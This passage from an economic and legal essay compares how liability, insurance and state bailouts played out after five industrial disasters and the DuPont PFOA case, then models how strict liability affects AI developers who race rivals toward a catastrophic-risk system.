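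In February 1989 the two sides settled for $470 million, a seventh of the claim. Union Carbide paid $425 million and the Indian company $45 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India’s bitter four-year fight with Union Carbide* (1989). Nobody ever decided whether Union Carbide, which owned 50.9% of the Indian company, was responsible for the factory. The Los Angeles Times' *Union Carbide to Pay India Gas Victims $470 Million* reported that Union Carbide's share price rose about 7% on the day of the settlement. As early as 1986, analysts expected insurance and a charge of $160 million to $185 million against earnings to cover the company's liability, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Outlook for Bhopal settlement gives Carbide sounder footing*.

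The Supreme Court based the settlement on an estimate of 3,000 deaths, allowing an average of 233,000 rupees (about $15,000) for each. It assumed 205,000 claims of all kinds, but officials eventually recorded 573,485, mostly for minor injuries. Divided equally among the recorded claims, the settlement comes to about $820 each before interest. The money could not be distributed until the court upheld the settlement in 1991.

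The court held in 1991 that the Indian government must make up any shortfall. The government later put its spending on relief and rehabilitation at 49.5 billion rupees, about $600 million at 2022 exchange rates. In 2010 it asked the court to make Union Carbide pay more, and the court refused in 2023. The judges also found that the government had never bought the medical insurance the court had ordered for at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later. They called this "gross negligence", according to LiveLaw's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023).

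### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers, and about four million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. BP eventually put its total cost at $61.6 billion (Claims Journal, 2016). That figure includes penalties as well as clean-up and compensation, so it is only a rough guide to the harm.

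Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, BP was strictly liable for all the clean-up costs but for only $75 million of other damages. The cap did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. Offshore operators did not have to prove that they could pay more than $150 million. BP largely insured itself and had net assets of about $100 billion.

BP waived the cap within weeks and, under pressure from the White House, agreed to a $20 billion trust for claims. By March 2012 the claims facility had paid $6.1 billion, about 80 times the cap, on more than 220,000 claims, and BP had spent another $14 billion on the response (Insurance Journal, 2012). In 2015 the company settled with the federal government and five Gulf states for $20.8 billion (Department of the Interior, *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*, 2015).

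BP had good reasons to pay. It had a large American business to protect, and the liability cap might not have applied, since a federal judge found in 2014 that the company had been grossly negligent. A driller with $1 billion of assets would have had the same legal duties but could have met almost none of them.

Tax deductions reduced BP's cost to $44 billion, so governments in effect bore the other $17.6 billion. This need not have weakened BP's incentive to take care, because a company can also deduct the cost of precautions. If tax relief reduces both costs by the same share, their relative size does not change.

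### Fukushima, 2011

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but officials attribute more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster, including evacuation. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of the accident, including dismantling the reactors, at 23.4 trillion yen.

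A 1961 law made the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), solely and strictly liable, with no upper limit. The law exempted damage caused by an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government refused to apply the exemption, even though the earthquake was the strongest ever recorded in Japan. TEPCO's nominal liability was therefore about as great as a legislature can impose.

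TEPCO had net assets of about 2.5 trillion yen. The law required it to arrange only 120 billion yen of cover for each plant. Private insurers would not cover earthquakes, so the government sold TEPCO that cover. TEPCO has collected 188.9 billion yen from these contracts, less than 1% of the estimated cost of the disaster.

TEPCO began provisional payments to evacuees within weeks of the Fukushima disaster. By April 2025 it had paid 11.55 trillion yen, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). About 4 trillion of that went to individuals, including people who had left their homes voluntarily. Most of the rest is in a category that covers businesses and decontamination. Some victims sued for more, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the first awards 11 years after the disaster. They averaged 380,000 yen (about $3,300) per person for some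 3,700 people, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Japan's top court orders damages for Fukushima victims in landmark decision*.

Almost all the money for these payments came from a state-backed body that the government created after the accident. It had given TEPCO 11.48 trillion yen by April 2026, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation*. The body recovers its money over decades, largely through charges on TEPCO and other nuclear operators, so electricity customers bear much of the cost. In 2012 the state also put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO and took control of it.

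### Lac-Mégantic, 2013

Early on July 6, 2013, an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, derailed and exploded. The accident killed 47 people and destroyed the town center, according to Insurance Journal (2015). The train's operator, a small railway called the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic, had C$25 million of liability insurance. The railway filed for bankruptcy a month after the accident, and a buyer later paid about US$15 million for the whole business.

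Victims had to prove fault, and the railway, the obvious defendant, had almost no money to pay them. They nevertheless shared a fund of C$460 million, 18 times the railway's insurance. The money came from other companies. Robert Keach, the American trustee in the bankruptcy, negotiated with those that had produced, sold or shipped the oil or supplied the tank cars. By January 2015 he and the other negotiators had raised nearly $200 million, according to *$200 million and climbing* (Sambides, 2015). The railway's founder, Edward Burkhardt, also contributed, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Victims of Quebec Oil-by-Rail Disaster Agree to 200 Million Settlement*.

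Companies that paid into the fund were released from further lawsuits over the accident, which gave the others a strong reason to join. According to Darpan Magazine, three companies held out at first, including Irving Oil, the refiner that was to receive the oil. Irving was eventually one of roughly 25 companies that paid. The first payments went out around the end of 2015, two and a half years after the accident.

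Digital Journal's *U.S. judge OKs $338 mn settlement in Canada rail disaster* reported that a slightly smaller version of the deal would give families of the dead C$111 million, about C$2.4 million per death, and the province and town C$220 million. Taxpayers bore much of the remaining cost. Quebec sought C$409 million from Canadian Pacific, the larger railway that had carried the oil part of the way and refused to join the fund, but a trial court rejected the claim in 2022.

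The fund worked because the train carried valuable cargo for large companies that plaintiffs could plausibly blame. Victims of a bankrupt company with no rich partners would have received little beyond its insurance.

### The PG&E wildfires, 2017 and 2018

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to much of northern and central California. Wildfires in October 2017 killed 44 people across the region. By early 2019 investigators had determined the causes of 19 of those fires and blamed PG&E's equipment for all but the deadliest. On November 8, 2018, a hook broke on a PG&E transmission tower and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise.

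California courts apply a doctrine called inverse condemnation to damage from public services. A utility whose equipment causes a fire must compensate property owners for their losses, even if it was not negligent. The courts reason that everyone who benefits from the service should share the cost, and they assume that a utility can raise its prices to cover it. But the state's utility regulator may refuse to allow the increase.

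PG&E wrote in *Wildfire-Related Contingencies*, a note in its 2018 accounts, that its liability for the 2017 and 2018 fires could exceed $30 billion. It had net assets of about $19 billion before the Camp Fire. It had $842 million of insurance for the 2017 fires and about $1.4 billion for the Camp Fire, including $200 million raised partly through a catastrophe bond. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, having lost about three-quarters of its market value since the Camp Fire (Fortune, 2019).

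The reorganized PG&E agreed to pay more than $25 billion for wildfire losses, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Insurers and governments received cash, but the fire victims' trust was to get half of its nominal $13.5 billion in PG&E shares. The victims became part-owners of the company that had burned their homes, and another big fire would have reduced their compensation. In mid-2021 the shares traded at around $10, but the trust needed about $14 to reach its target. The trust had paid out only $436 million by then, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better*.

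The shares later recovered, and the trust sold the last of them in December 2023. By then its assets exceeded the promised $13.5 billion, but the claims against it were much larger. The trust awarded victims $19.57 billion and paid $13.96 billion of it (Fire Victim Trust, 2026). The last distribution came in October 2026, almost eight years after the Camp Fire, and raised victims' payments to 71.25% of their awards.

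The victims have so far borne the remaining $5.6 billion. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law requiring regulators to explore ways for utilities to make up such shortfalls (Vasek, 2026, *Newsom signs law to help Camp Fire survivors seek full settlement awards*). The recommendations are due by 2028 (FireRescue1, 2026, *Calif. governor signs bill ordering study on compensating PG&E wildfire victims*).

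### The figures compared

| Disaster | Deaths | Estimated loss | Liability rule | Company's resources beforehand | Paid, and when | Who bore the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | 5,479 (official count) | $3.3 billion (India's claim) | Strict, later absolute | About $65 million in India; parent's total assets about $10 billion | $470 million in 1989, free for victims from 1991 | Victims and the Indian state |
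| Deepwater Horizon | 11 | $61.6 billion (BP's own cost) | Strict, with a $75 million cap on most damages | Net assets of about $100 billion; largely self-insured | $61.6 billion, from 2010 | Governments, through $17.6 billion of tax relief |
| Fukushima | More than 2,300 after the disaster | 23.4 trillion yen | Strict and unlimited | Net assets of about 2.5 trillion yen; 120 billion yen of state cover per plant | 11.55 trillion yen by April 2025 | State-backed fund and electricity customers |
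| Lac-Mégantic | 47 | At least C$460 million | Fault | Business worth about US$15 million; C$25 million of insurance | C$460 million, from around the end of 2015 | Canadian taxpayers |
| PG&E wildfires | 44 (2017, all fires) and 85 (2018) | More than $30 billion | Strict for property damage | Net assets of about $19 billion; $842 million of insurance (2017) and $1.4 billion (2018) | $13.96 billion to the victims' trust's claimants by October 2026, within a total above $25 billion | Victims and insurers |

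In Shavell's model, the larger the harm is relative to a company's assets, the further its care falls short under strict liability. The harm was nearly 30 times the railway's assets, about 9 times TEPCO's, and only about 1.6 times PG&E's, while BP could pay in full. For Union Carbide, the ratio was about 50 if only its Indian assets were at risk, but below 1 if all its assets were.

Inability to pay is therefore a good explanation for the railway's carelessness and a possible one for TEPCO's conduct. It explains less about PG&E's conduct, because PG&E stood to lose an amount equal to roughly 60% of the harm it caused. It doesn't explain BP's conduct, because BP could pay for all the harm it caused.

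### Whether liability had made the companies careful

These five cases can show what the companies knew and whether the prospect of paying affected what they did about it. They cannot show how many other disasters liability prevented, because the list includes only disasters that happened. If the threat of lawsuits had stopped 19 of every 20 disasters that would otherwise have occurred, a list of the remaining ones would look much the same as if it had stopped none.

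The best evidence comes from the Butte County District Attorney's report on the Camp Fire, which is an exhibit to a consumer group's filing, *Comments of The Utility Reform Network on the Request for Safety Certification* (Long, 2020). The hook that broke had been wearing away for almost 100 years, and investigators believed the wear had been visible for at least 50. PG&E's laboratory had examined similar wear on another line in 1987. The company stopped routine climbing inspections in 1995 and did not resume them, even though consultants advised it in 2010 to have workers climb its towers every three to five years.

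PG&E relied mainly on helicopter patrols. In 2001 a worker spent about 10 hours flying over the line that later started the fire. In 2018 one worker covered that line and five others, a total of 1,708 structures, in 5.7 hours, or about 12 seconds per structure. Spending on inspections reduced PG&E's profit, whereas the company could charge customers for replacing equipment and earn a margin on it.

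PG&E did assess risk, but badly. In 2014 it scored projects from 3 to 30,000 for their effects on safety, the environment and the reliability of supply. Five towers on the same line had collapsed in 2012, and the project to replace them scored 180. It got the lowest possible safety score because the site was remote and a falling temporary pole was unlikely to hit anyone. The scorers also assumed the poles would fall only in heavy rain, when a wildfire could not start. California was then in a severe drought, and PG&E's records listed wind as a leading cause of such failures.

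PG&E had also paid for earlier disasters. One of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people, and the company paid $558 million in claims and $1.6 billion in regulatory penalties. The district attorney found that similar failures of inspection and record-keeping led to the Camp Fire eight years later. PG&E's largest recent warning about wildfires, a 2015 fire in Butte County, cost its shareholders very little. The company recorded $1.1 billion of claims, but insurers covered $982 million. The remaining $118 million was less than 1% of PG&E's revenue for the first nine months of 2018, as reported in its *Third Quarter 2018 Form 10 Q* (2018).

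The other companies had warnings too. Inspectors from Union Carbide reported in 1982 that the Bhopal factory could have a serious leak. On the night of the accident, several of its safety systems were out of use. TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could reach the plant, which was protected against about 6 meters. Shareholders later sued executives for not acting on that calculation. BP had a fatal refinery explosion five years before the blowout. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the railway's managers had neglected safety and that the driver had set seven hand brakes on the train when at least 17 were needed.

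So at least some of the dangers were foreseeable, and the precautions the companies skipped were often ordinary. This favors negligence law, because in most of these cases plaintiffs could name a specific failure without estimating a probability. It is less encouraging about deterrence, since TEPCO had operated under unlimited liability for decades and still did not waterproof its emergency generators.

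### What changed afterwards

PG&E began sending climbers up its transmission towers within six days of the Camp Fire. It then inspected all its lines in areas of high fire risk and found thousands of unrecorded faults. It could evidently have done this earlier. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter (*PG&E pleads guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over Camp fire*, Los Angeles Times, 2020), and a federal judge supervising its probation for the San Bruno explosion ordered further inspections. With so many pressures acting at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the prospect of paying victims.

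The improvement was also incomplete. In October 2019, while PG&E was in bankruptcy, one of its transmission lines started the Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 buildings. PG&E's chief executive later testified that "sometimes things just break". The company's *2026 CPUC Safety Culture Briefing* (2026) credits a monitoring program with preventing 21 fires between January 2025 and June 2026.

Attorney General Loretta Lynch presented the BP settlement as a warning to other companies, as quoted in Claims Journal's *BP Oil Spill Settlement Finalized, Rises to More Than $20B* (2015). But Congress left the cap on damages in place, and the Interior Department raised it only for inflation, to about $134 million. The next operator to cause a large spill may lack both BP's money and its reasons to pay.

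Canada went further with a 2015 law that makes railways carrying crude oil liable without proof of fault, up to the amount of insurance they must hold. That minimum now ranges from C$25 million for railways that carry little or no dangerous cargo to C$1 billion for the largest carriers. Oil shippers pay a levy into a fund that covers losses beyond the insured amount. This is close to Shavell's remedy for firms that can't pay, and it collects money from oil companies in advance instead of leaving a bankruptcy trustee to pursue them. Japan, by contrast, kept operators' liability unlimited when it amended its nuclear law in 2018, and left the required cover at 120 billion yen.

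### When the state steps in

Governments paid part of the cost after all five disasters. Such payments weaken deterrence if they spare the firm's shareholders some of the loss. The firm in the earlier example has $10 billion of assets and could take a precaution that would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. If the state pays victims only after the firm has lost everything, the precaution is still worth $5 million to the firm. If the state instead rescues the firm and lets its shareholders keep $4 billion, the precaution is worth only $3 million.

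The order that India make up any shortfall for the Bhopal victims did not change what Union Carbide paid. Japan's rescue of TEPCO, by contrast, partly protected the company's investors. TEPCO's shares lost more than 90% of their value, but its shareholders were not wiped out, and its banks and bondholders were paid in full. A lender who expects that treatment has little reason to charge a dangerous company more interest. The government had a strong practical reason for the rescue, because TEPCO supplied Tokyo's electricity and had to manage the wrecked reactors. There is no evidence that TEPCO's managers had counted on being rescued, but managers of a similarly essential company might do so now.

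PG&E's original shareholders also kept part of the company while fire victims received less than three-quarters of their awards. Creditors are normally paid before shareholders in bankruptcy, but the victims voted for the reorganization plan. They were under some pressure because PG&E had to leave bankruptcy by June 30, 2020, to qualify for a new state wildfire fund.

Utilities and their customers finance that fund, which is now paying claims from three fires, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council's *Meeting Materials* (2026). PG&E's accounts show that it has claimed back from the fund what it paid above $1 billion after the Kincade Fire and later fires. A utility must repay the fund if regulators find that it acted unreasonably, but the law generally caps the repayment. Future victims are therefore more likely to be paid in full and on time, while shareholders have less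 to lose from a very large fire than they did in 2018.

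## Why managers and firms discount rare disasters

A company that could pay every claim in full may still spend too little on preventing a rare disaster. In Shavell's models, a solvent firm weighs the cost of a precaution against the true expected harm. But managers may misjudge the probability, expect to leave the company before a disaster happens, or care little about a court judgment decades away.

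Suppose a company with $100 billion of assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. Spending $50 million on repairs would halve that chance for 20 years, reducing expected harm by $10 million a year. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, roughly what it could earn by investing elsewhere, those savings are worth about $85 million today. That is more than the repairs cost, so the company should make them.

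### Four reasons to skip the repairs

Trout, drawing on the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, explains that people seem either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to give them far too much weight. A manager who rounds 0.1% down to zero sees no benefit in the repairs. But worry can make people pay attention to a risk at lower probabilities.

Optimism is a different mistake, which Trout describes as estimating the average risk correctly but believing that one's own is lower. A manager might accept that similar companies face a 0.1% chance of disaster but put their own company's chance at 0.02%. The repairs then seem worth only $17 million. AI developers are probably more prone to optimism than to rounding down, because some have publicly warned of catastrophe. A founder can believe both that AI might kill millions of people and that their own company will handle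 it safely.

A manager may also judge the risk correctly but expect to leave in four years. The savings over that time are worth about $32 million, less than the repairs cost. The company's accounts will probably show only the cost, because there is just a 1 in 500 chance that the repairs prevent a disaster within four years, and a bonus based on annual profit would shrink. Trout quotes John Downer, who studies the safety of complex technologies and thinks this makes it hard to hold managers accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

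Delay weakens deterrence even when managers make no mistakes and act only for shareholders. At a 10% return, a company can cover a $1 billion judgment due in 20 years by investing about $149 million today ($1 billion ÷ 1.1²⁰). If victims in the example were paid 20 years after the disaster, the repairs would be worth only $13 million to the company.

If the harm will happen in 20 years, some of the company's discounting may be legitimate, because society might also discount the harm, though probably at a lower rate. At 3%, $1 billion of harm in 20 years counts as $554 million today. But if the harm happens now and the company pays 20 years later, the company gains from the delay at the victims' expense.

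### DuPont in 1984

DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales 2026) reconstructs one of the company's decisions from internal documents that came out in later lawsuits. By May 1984, people at DuPont knew that PFOA did not break down and that it built up in human blood. They had just found it in tap water near the company's plant in West Virginia. The heads of the business units met to choose between giving up PFOA, installing equipment to reduce the emissions, and carrying on as before. They carried on, and DuPont more than doubled production.

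An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in 1984 values. Shapira and Zingales estimate the harm from continuing to pollute at $369 million or more, counting only six diseases among 70,000 people living nearby. Between 1997 and 2017, DuPont incurred about $1.1 billion in fines and settlement costs. Discounted at 9.8%, the interest rate on US Treasury bills at the time, they were worth about $100 million in 1984. The largest payment, $670 million in 2017, accounts for about $31 million of that.

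Because payment would come years later, the $1.1 billion DuPont might owe was equivalent to only $100 million in 1984. That was still far more than the $18.8 million it saved by polluting, so polluting was profitable only if the chance of having to pay was below 19%. If the whole $1.1 billion had been due in 1984, the chance would have had to be below 2%.

Shapira and Zingales think the managers would have put the chance below 19%. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks late. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined, so most known risks had probably gone unreported. Shapira and Zingales also list four unlikely events that led to DuPont's payments, including the decision of a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies to take the victims' side. If each had a 50% chance,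 the chance of all four was about 6%. This argument is weaker, because 6% is the chance of being caught in that particular way, and DuPont might have been caught in another.

The documents do not show whether DuPont's managers made a cold calculation or deceived themselves. A memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales respond that the memo left out key facts known elsewhere in the company. They also cite insiders who called PFOA DuPont's "number one legal issue", but they date this to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the phrase is weak evidence of what managers expected in 1984.

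The people in charge had little to fear personally. Most directors were in an incentive plan that paid according to the company's earnings. By the time the press began covering PFOA seriously in 2003, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched two news databases and found that coverage of PFOA did not name the business executives involved.

PFOA did steady damage over decades, so the case is good evidence about delay and short horizons but not about how managers treat a small chance of sudden disaster.

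### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP set aside $1.6 billion for victims and legal bills, according to The Independent, and could easily afford it. Two inquiries gave different explanations for the company's neglect.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, blamed the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of the company. BP acquired the refinery in a 1998 merger. The Board found that executives ordered 25% budget cuts in 1999 and 2004 despite growing warnings about safety, the NZ Herald reported. The refinery also had three fatal accidents in the year before the explosion. According to the Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a 2002 study warned of a major incident, and "Texas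 City kills someone" was identified as a "key risk" for 2005. Some people at BP clearly thought a deadly accident was possible.

The other inquiry was by a panel that BP set up on the Board's recommendation, led by former secretary of state James Baker. It found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents, CBS News reported. It found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money, according to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007).

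Everyday injuries are common enough to show a trend from year to year, but they are little help in estimating the chance of an explosion. A record free of explosions is little help either, because a plant with a 1% chance of a major explosion each year has an 82% chance of going 20 years without one. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that a workforce can become complacent and "forget to be afraid" after years without an accident.

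Both explanations could be true, since managers who take a low injury rate as proof of safety will see less danger in cutting the maintenance budget. BP rejected the Board's account, and BP's own investigation did not list budget decisions among the root causes, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. Neither explanation involves BP being unable to pay damages. If the Baker panel was right, the threat of larger damages might have made BP more careful about the injuries it was counting without making an explosion less likely.

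### How large companies plan for catastrophe

*Mastering Catastrophic Risk* (Kunreuther and Useem, 2018) draws on interviews with directors, executives and managers at more than 100 S&P 500 companies. It reports that some decision makers consider a disaster so unlikely that it falls below their "threshold level of concern". Many firms also resist paying for protection up front. The interviews show how managers describe their own thinking, but not how often companies skip precautions that are worth the cost. A fund linked to the insurer Travelers, which has an interest in companies taking rare risks seriously, paid for the research.

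One of their remedies is to state the risk over a longer period. A 1 in 100 chance each year is a chance of more than 1 in 4 over 30 years, which is harder to ignore. This helps less with the rarest disasters, because a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance is only about 3% over 30 years, and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance is about 0.3%.

Companies do learn from disasters. Kunreuther and Useem say that many firms improved their planning after the terrorist attacks of 2001, Hurricane Katrina, the 2008 financial crisis and Japan's 2011 earthquake. Trout notes that older firms in industries that have had catastrophes tend to manage the risk of another better. Frontier AI is a young industry that has not yet had a catastrophe to learn from.

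### What pushes the other way

A company that fails loses its future profits as well as its current assets. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that includes this loss. The firm in the earlier examples had $10 billion of assets and a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, so halving that chance was worth $5 million to it. If it also expects future profits worth $30 billion, it has $40 billion to lose, and the same precaution is worth $20 million. In the model, a firm whose main danger is a lawsuit can take more care than is efficient.

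Suppose instead that a firm's main danger is running out of money, and that the $20 million precaution would raise its chance of ordinary business failure by 0.1 percentage points. That would reduce its expected future profit by $30 million, so the firm is better off skipping the precaution. Fear of failure therefore makes a secure company more careful but may make a struggling start-up less careful.

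Insurance can make companies pay for the risk of a distant loss every year. If an insurer covered the $20 billion harm at a fair price and could verify the repairs, it would cut the yearly premium from $20 million to $10 million once they were made. The repairs would cost the company about $6 million a year if it spread the $50 million over 20 years at 10%. Making them would therefore raise reported profits every year, even for the manager who leaves after four years. But insurers have short horizons too, because an underwriter can sell underpriced policies now and leave the losses to a successor. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so they may not have to plan for a 1 in 1,000 disaster.

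Reputation deters less than investors' reactions to disasters suggest. Kunreuther and Useem studied large companies whose shares had fallen at least 20 percentage points behind their industry within ten trading days. After disasters, the shares took 58 weeks on average to recover. Kunreuther told Brunswick Group's *The New 80/20* that investors now "put a price on failing to avert significant risk". But Shapira and Zingales cite research showing that companies lose little reputation when they harm outsiders rather than customers or business partners. They conclude that reputation deters best when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain. Harm from a sudden catastrophe would be much more immediate than harm from PFOA, and the managers responsible would probably still be in their jobs.

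Leaders may also fear for their own lives, which gives them a reason to be careful even without courts. But this incentive is small compared with the harm, because each leader weighs only their own death. At the official value of $13.7 million for each expected death prevented, an average person would pay about $6,850 to reduce their own chance of dying by 0.05 percentage points. An executive willing to pay 100 times as much would pay $685,000. Leaders may also care about their families and strangers, but that depends on their character. Fear for their own lives also doesn't apply to distant disasters, as Bhopal was for Union Carbide's managers in the United States. A leader who expects a careless rival to build the same technology anyway may even see going ahead as the safer choice.

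### Whether higher damages would help

The table shows how large the damages would have to be for the decision maker to think the $50 million repairs worth making.

| Decision maker | What the repairs seem worth | Damages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the risk correctly and expects prompt payment | $85 million | The actual harm, $20 billion, is more than enough |
| Treats a 0.1% chance as zero | Nothing | No amount is enough |
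| Thinks the company's risk is a fifth of the average | $17 million | About $59 billion |
| Will leave in four years | $32 million | About $32 billion, if the manager bore the company's loss |
| Expects payment 20 years after the disaster | $13 million | About $79 billion |

Delay is the easiest of these to correct, because courts can add interest to an award. Compound interest at 10% for 20 years turns $1 billion into $6.7 billion, which costs the company $1 billion in today's money. Simple interest gives only $3 billion, worth $446 million today. Shapira and Zingales say that most courts award simple interest and most states cap the rate, and they want courts to compound it. Interest normally runs only from when the victims' claim arises, so it doesn't cover the years between a bad decision and the harm. Faster trials would also help. If DuPont had paid ten years sooner, its $100 million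 cost would have been $255 million, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of being caught was below 7.4%.

For a catastrophe, interest soon raises the damages above what the company owns. Full interest on the $20 billion harm would bring the damages to $135 billion, more than the company's $100 billion of assets.

Larger awards also give a company more reason to hide what it knows. A DuPont lawyer held workshops on what employees should not write down about PFOA. In 1991, executives turned down a request to fund research into the chemical's effects and decided to "do the study after we are sued".

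Higher damages can offset a manager's optimism if the manager still gives the disaster some chance, but a court would have to guess how optimistic the manager was. Higher damages do less to correct for short tenure, because a manager's bonus cannot fall below zero however much the company owes. Kunreuther and Useem recommend paying executives over several years with incentives such as stock options. Options lengthen a manager's horizon, but their value cannot fall below zero either, so the manager bears little of a very large loss. Making executives personally liable would affect them more directly.

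Multiplying the damages has no effect on a manager who treats the disaster as impossible, because the expected liability he calculates is still zero. A regulator can require the repairs regardless of what the manager believes. An insurer can quote a $20 million yearly premium, which is much harder to ignore than a 0.1% chance of disaster. Kunreuther and Useem advise companies to treat expensive insurance as a sign that a risk may not be worth taking unless the potential returns are large.

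## Developers racing rivals who would build anyway

A developer's managers may judge the danger of a new model correctly and still hurry, because they expect a rival to build the same thing if they hold back. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, quotes Elon Musk, who moved slowly on AI until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Such managers expect that slowing down would lose them the prize without reducing the danger. A simple game shows that it is only partly right to conclude that the threat of damages cannot deter them.

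### A race between two firms

Two firms compete to build a powerful new system, and the one that finishes first earns $200 billion. Each can build carefully or fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast firm beats a careful one 70% of the time. The winner's system has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe if it was built carefully and a 5% chance if it was built fast. The winner is strictly liable, but neither firm can pay more than the $100 billion it owns.

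| Firm | Rival | Firm's chance of winning | Firm's expected profit after liability | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50% | $99.5 billion | 1% |
| Careful | Fast | 30% | $59.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Fast | Careful | 70% | $136.5 billion | 3.8% |
| Fast | Fast | 50% | $97.5 billion | 5% |

Against a fast rival, speed raises the firm's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth $40 billion. It also raises the chance that the firm wins and then causes a catastrophe from 0.3% to 2.5%, which adds $2.2 billion of expected liability. So the firm goes fast. It would also go fast against a careful rival, where speed gains the same $40 billion and adds $3 billion of expected liability. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms go fast and each expects $97.5 billion, though each would expect $99.5 billion if both took care.

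Against a fast rival, speed stops being worthwhile once the firm stands to lose about $1.8 trillion in a catastrophe ($40 billion ÷ 2.2%). A firm that could pay the full $10 trillion would build carefully even in a race, because speed would add $220 billion to its expected liability. Liability fails to deter speed here only because the firm's payments stop at $100 billion. Counting the prize as a further loss in a catastrophe changes little, since with $300 billion at stake speed adds only $6.6 billion to the firm's expected loss.

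One firm's restraint also reduces the total risk by less than it reduces the firm's own. If the firm builds carefully and its rival doesn't, the firm's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 2.5% to 0.3%. But the rival wins more often, so its chance rises from 2.5% to 3.5%, and the total falls only from 5% to 3.8%. If the firm withdrew from the race, the total would stay at 5%.

### Changing the assumptions

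If courts could collect very large sums from both firms, care would become easier to sustain. A firm with a careful rival would stop gaining from speed once it had about $1.3 trillion at stake, compared with $1.8 trillion if its rival were building fast. With $1.5 trillion at stake, each firm would therefore build carefully if it expected the other to, and fast if it expected the other to build fast. Both outcomes are stable, so the firms would need a reason to trust each other as well as to fear the courts.

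A rival may be beyond the courts' reach. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, notes that victims may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in their country, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Governments, which could run such projects themselves, are often immune from suit. If the rival pays nothing and always goes fast, even a $1.8 trillion threat against the domestic firm reduces the risk only to 3.8%.

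If the foreign rival is more reckless and its system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the domestic firm's care reduces the total risk only from 7.5% to 7.3%. If the rival's figure were above 11%, care would increase the total risk. This is the strongest argument for a developer that says it must stay ahead. But the developer is relying on its own estimate of how reckless its rival is, and two rivals can each believe the other is more reckless.

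Liability works even under the $100 billion limit if the prize is less than $11 billion. If winning is worth $10 billion, for example, speed gains the firm $2 billion and costs it $2.2 billion, so it takes care. Liability also works on precautions that don't slow the firm down. A $500 million safeguard that halved the 5% risk without delaying the system would save a fast firm $1.25 billion in expected liability, so the firm would buy it.

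The result also depends on the rival not responding. If the rival will match whatever the firm does, the firm is choosing between $99.5 billion and $97.5 billion, and the whole $2 billion difference comes from liability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma partly for this reason, arguing that racing isn't in a developer's own interest because it makes opponents more likely to race.

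### What other models of the race add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

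Suppose n teams are racing and none knows how capable any of them is. Each chooses a safety level s, the probability that its system avoids disaster if it wins. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, where µ is how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding the race. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, where e is its enmity toward its rivals. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway and now does so with a more dangerous system. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With half the enmity, two teams choose complete safety. If two fully hostile teams learn how capable they are, the chance of disaster rises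 from a half to two-thirds.

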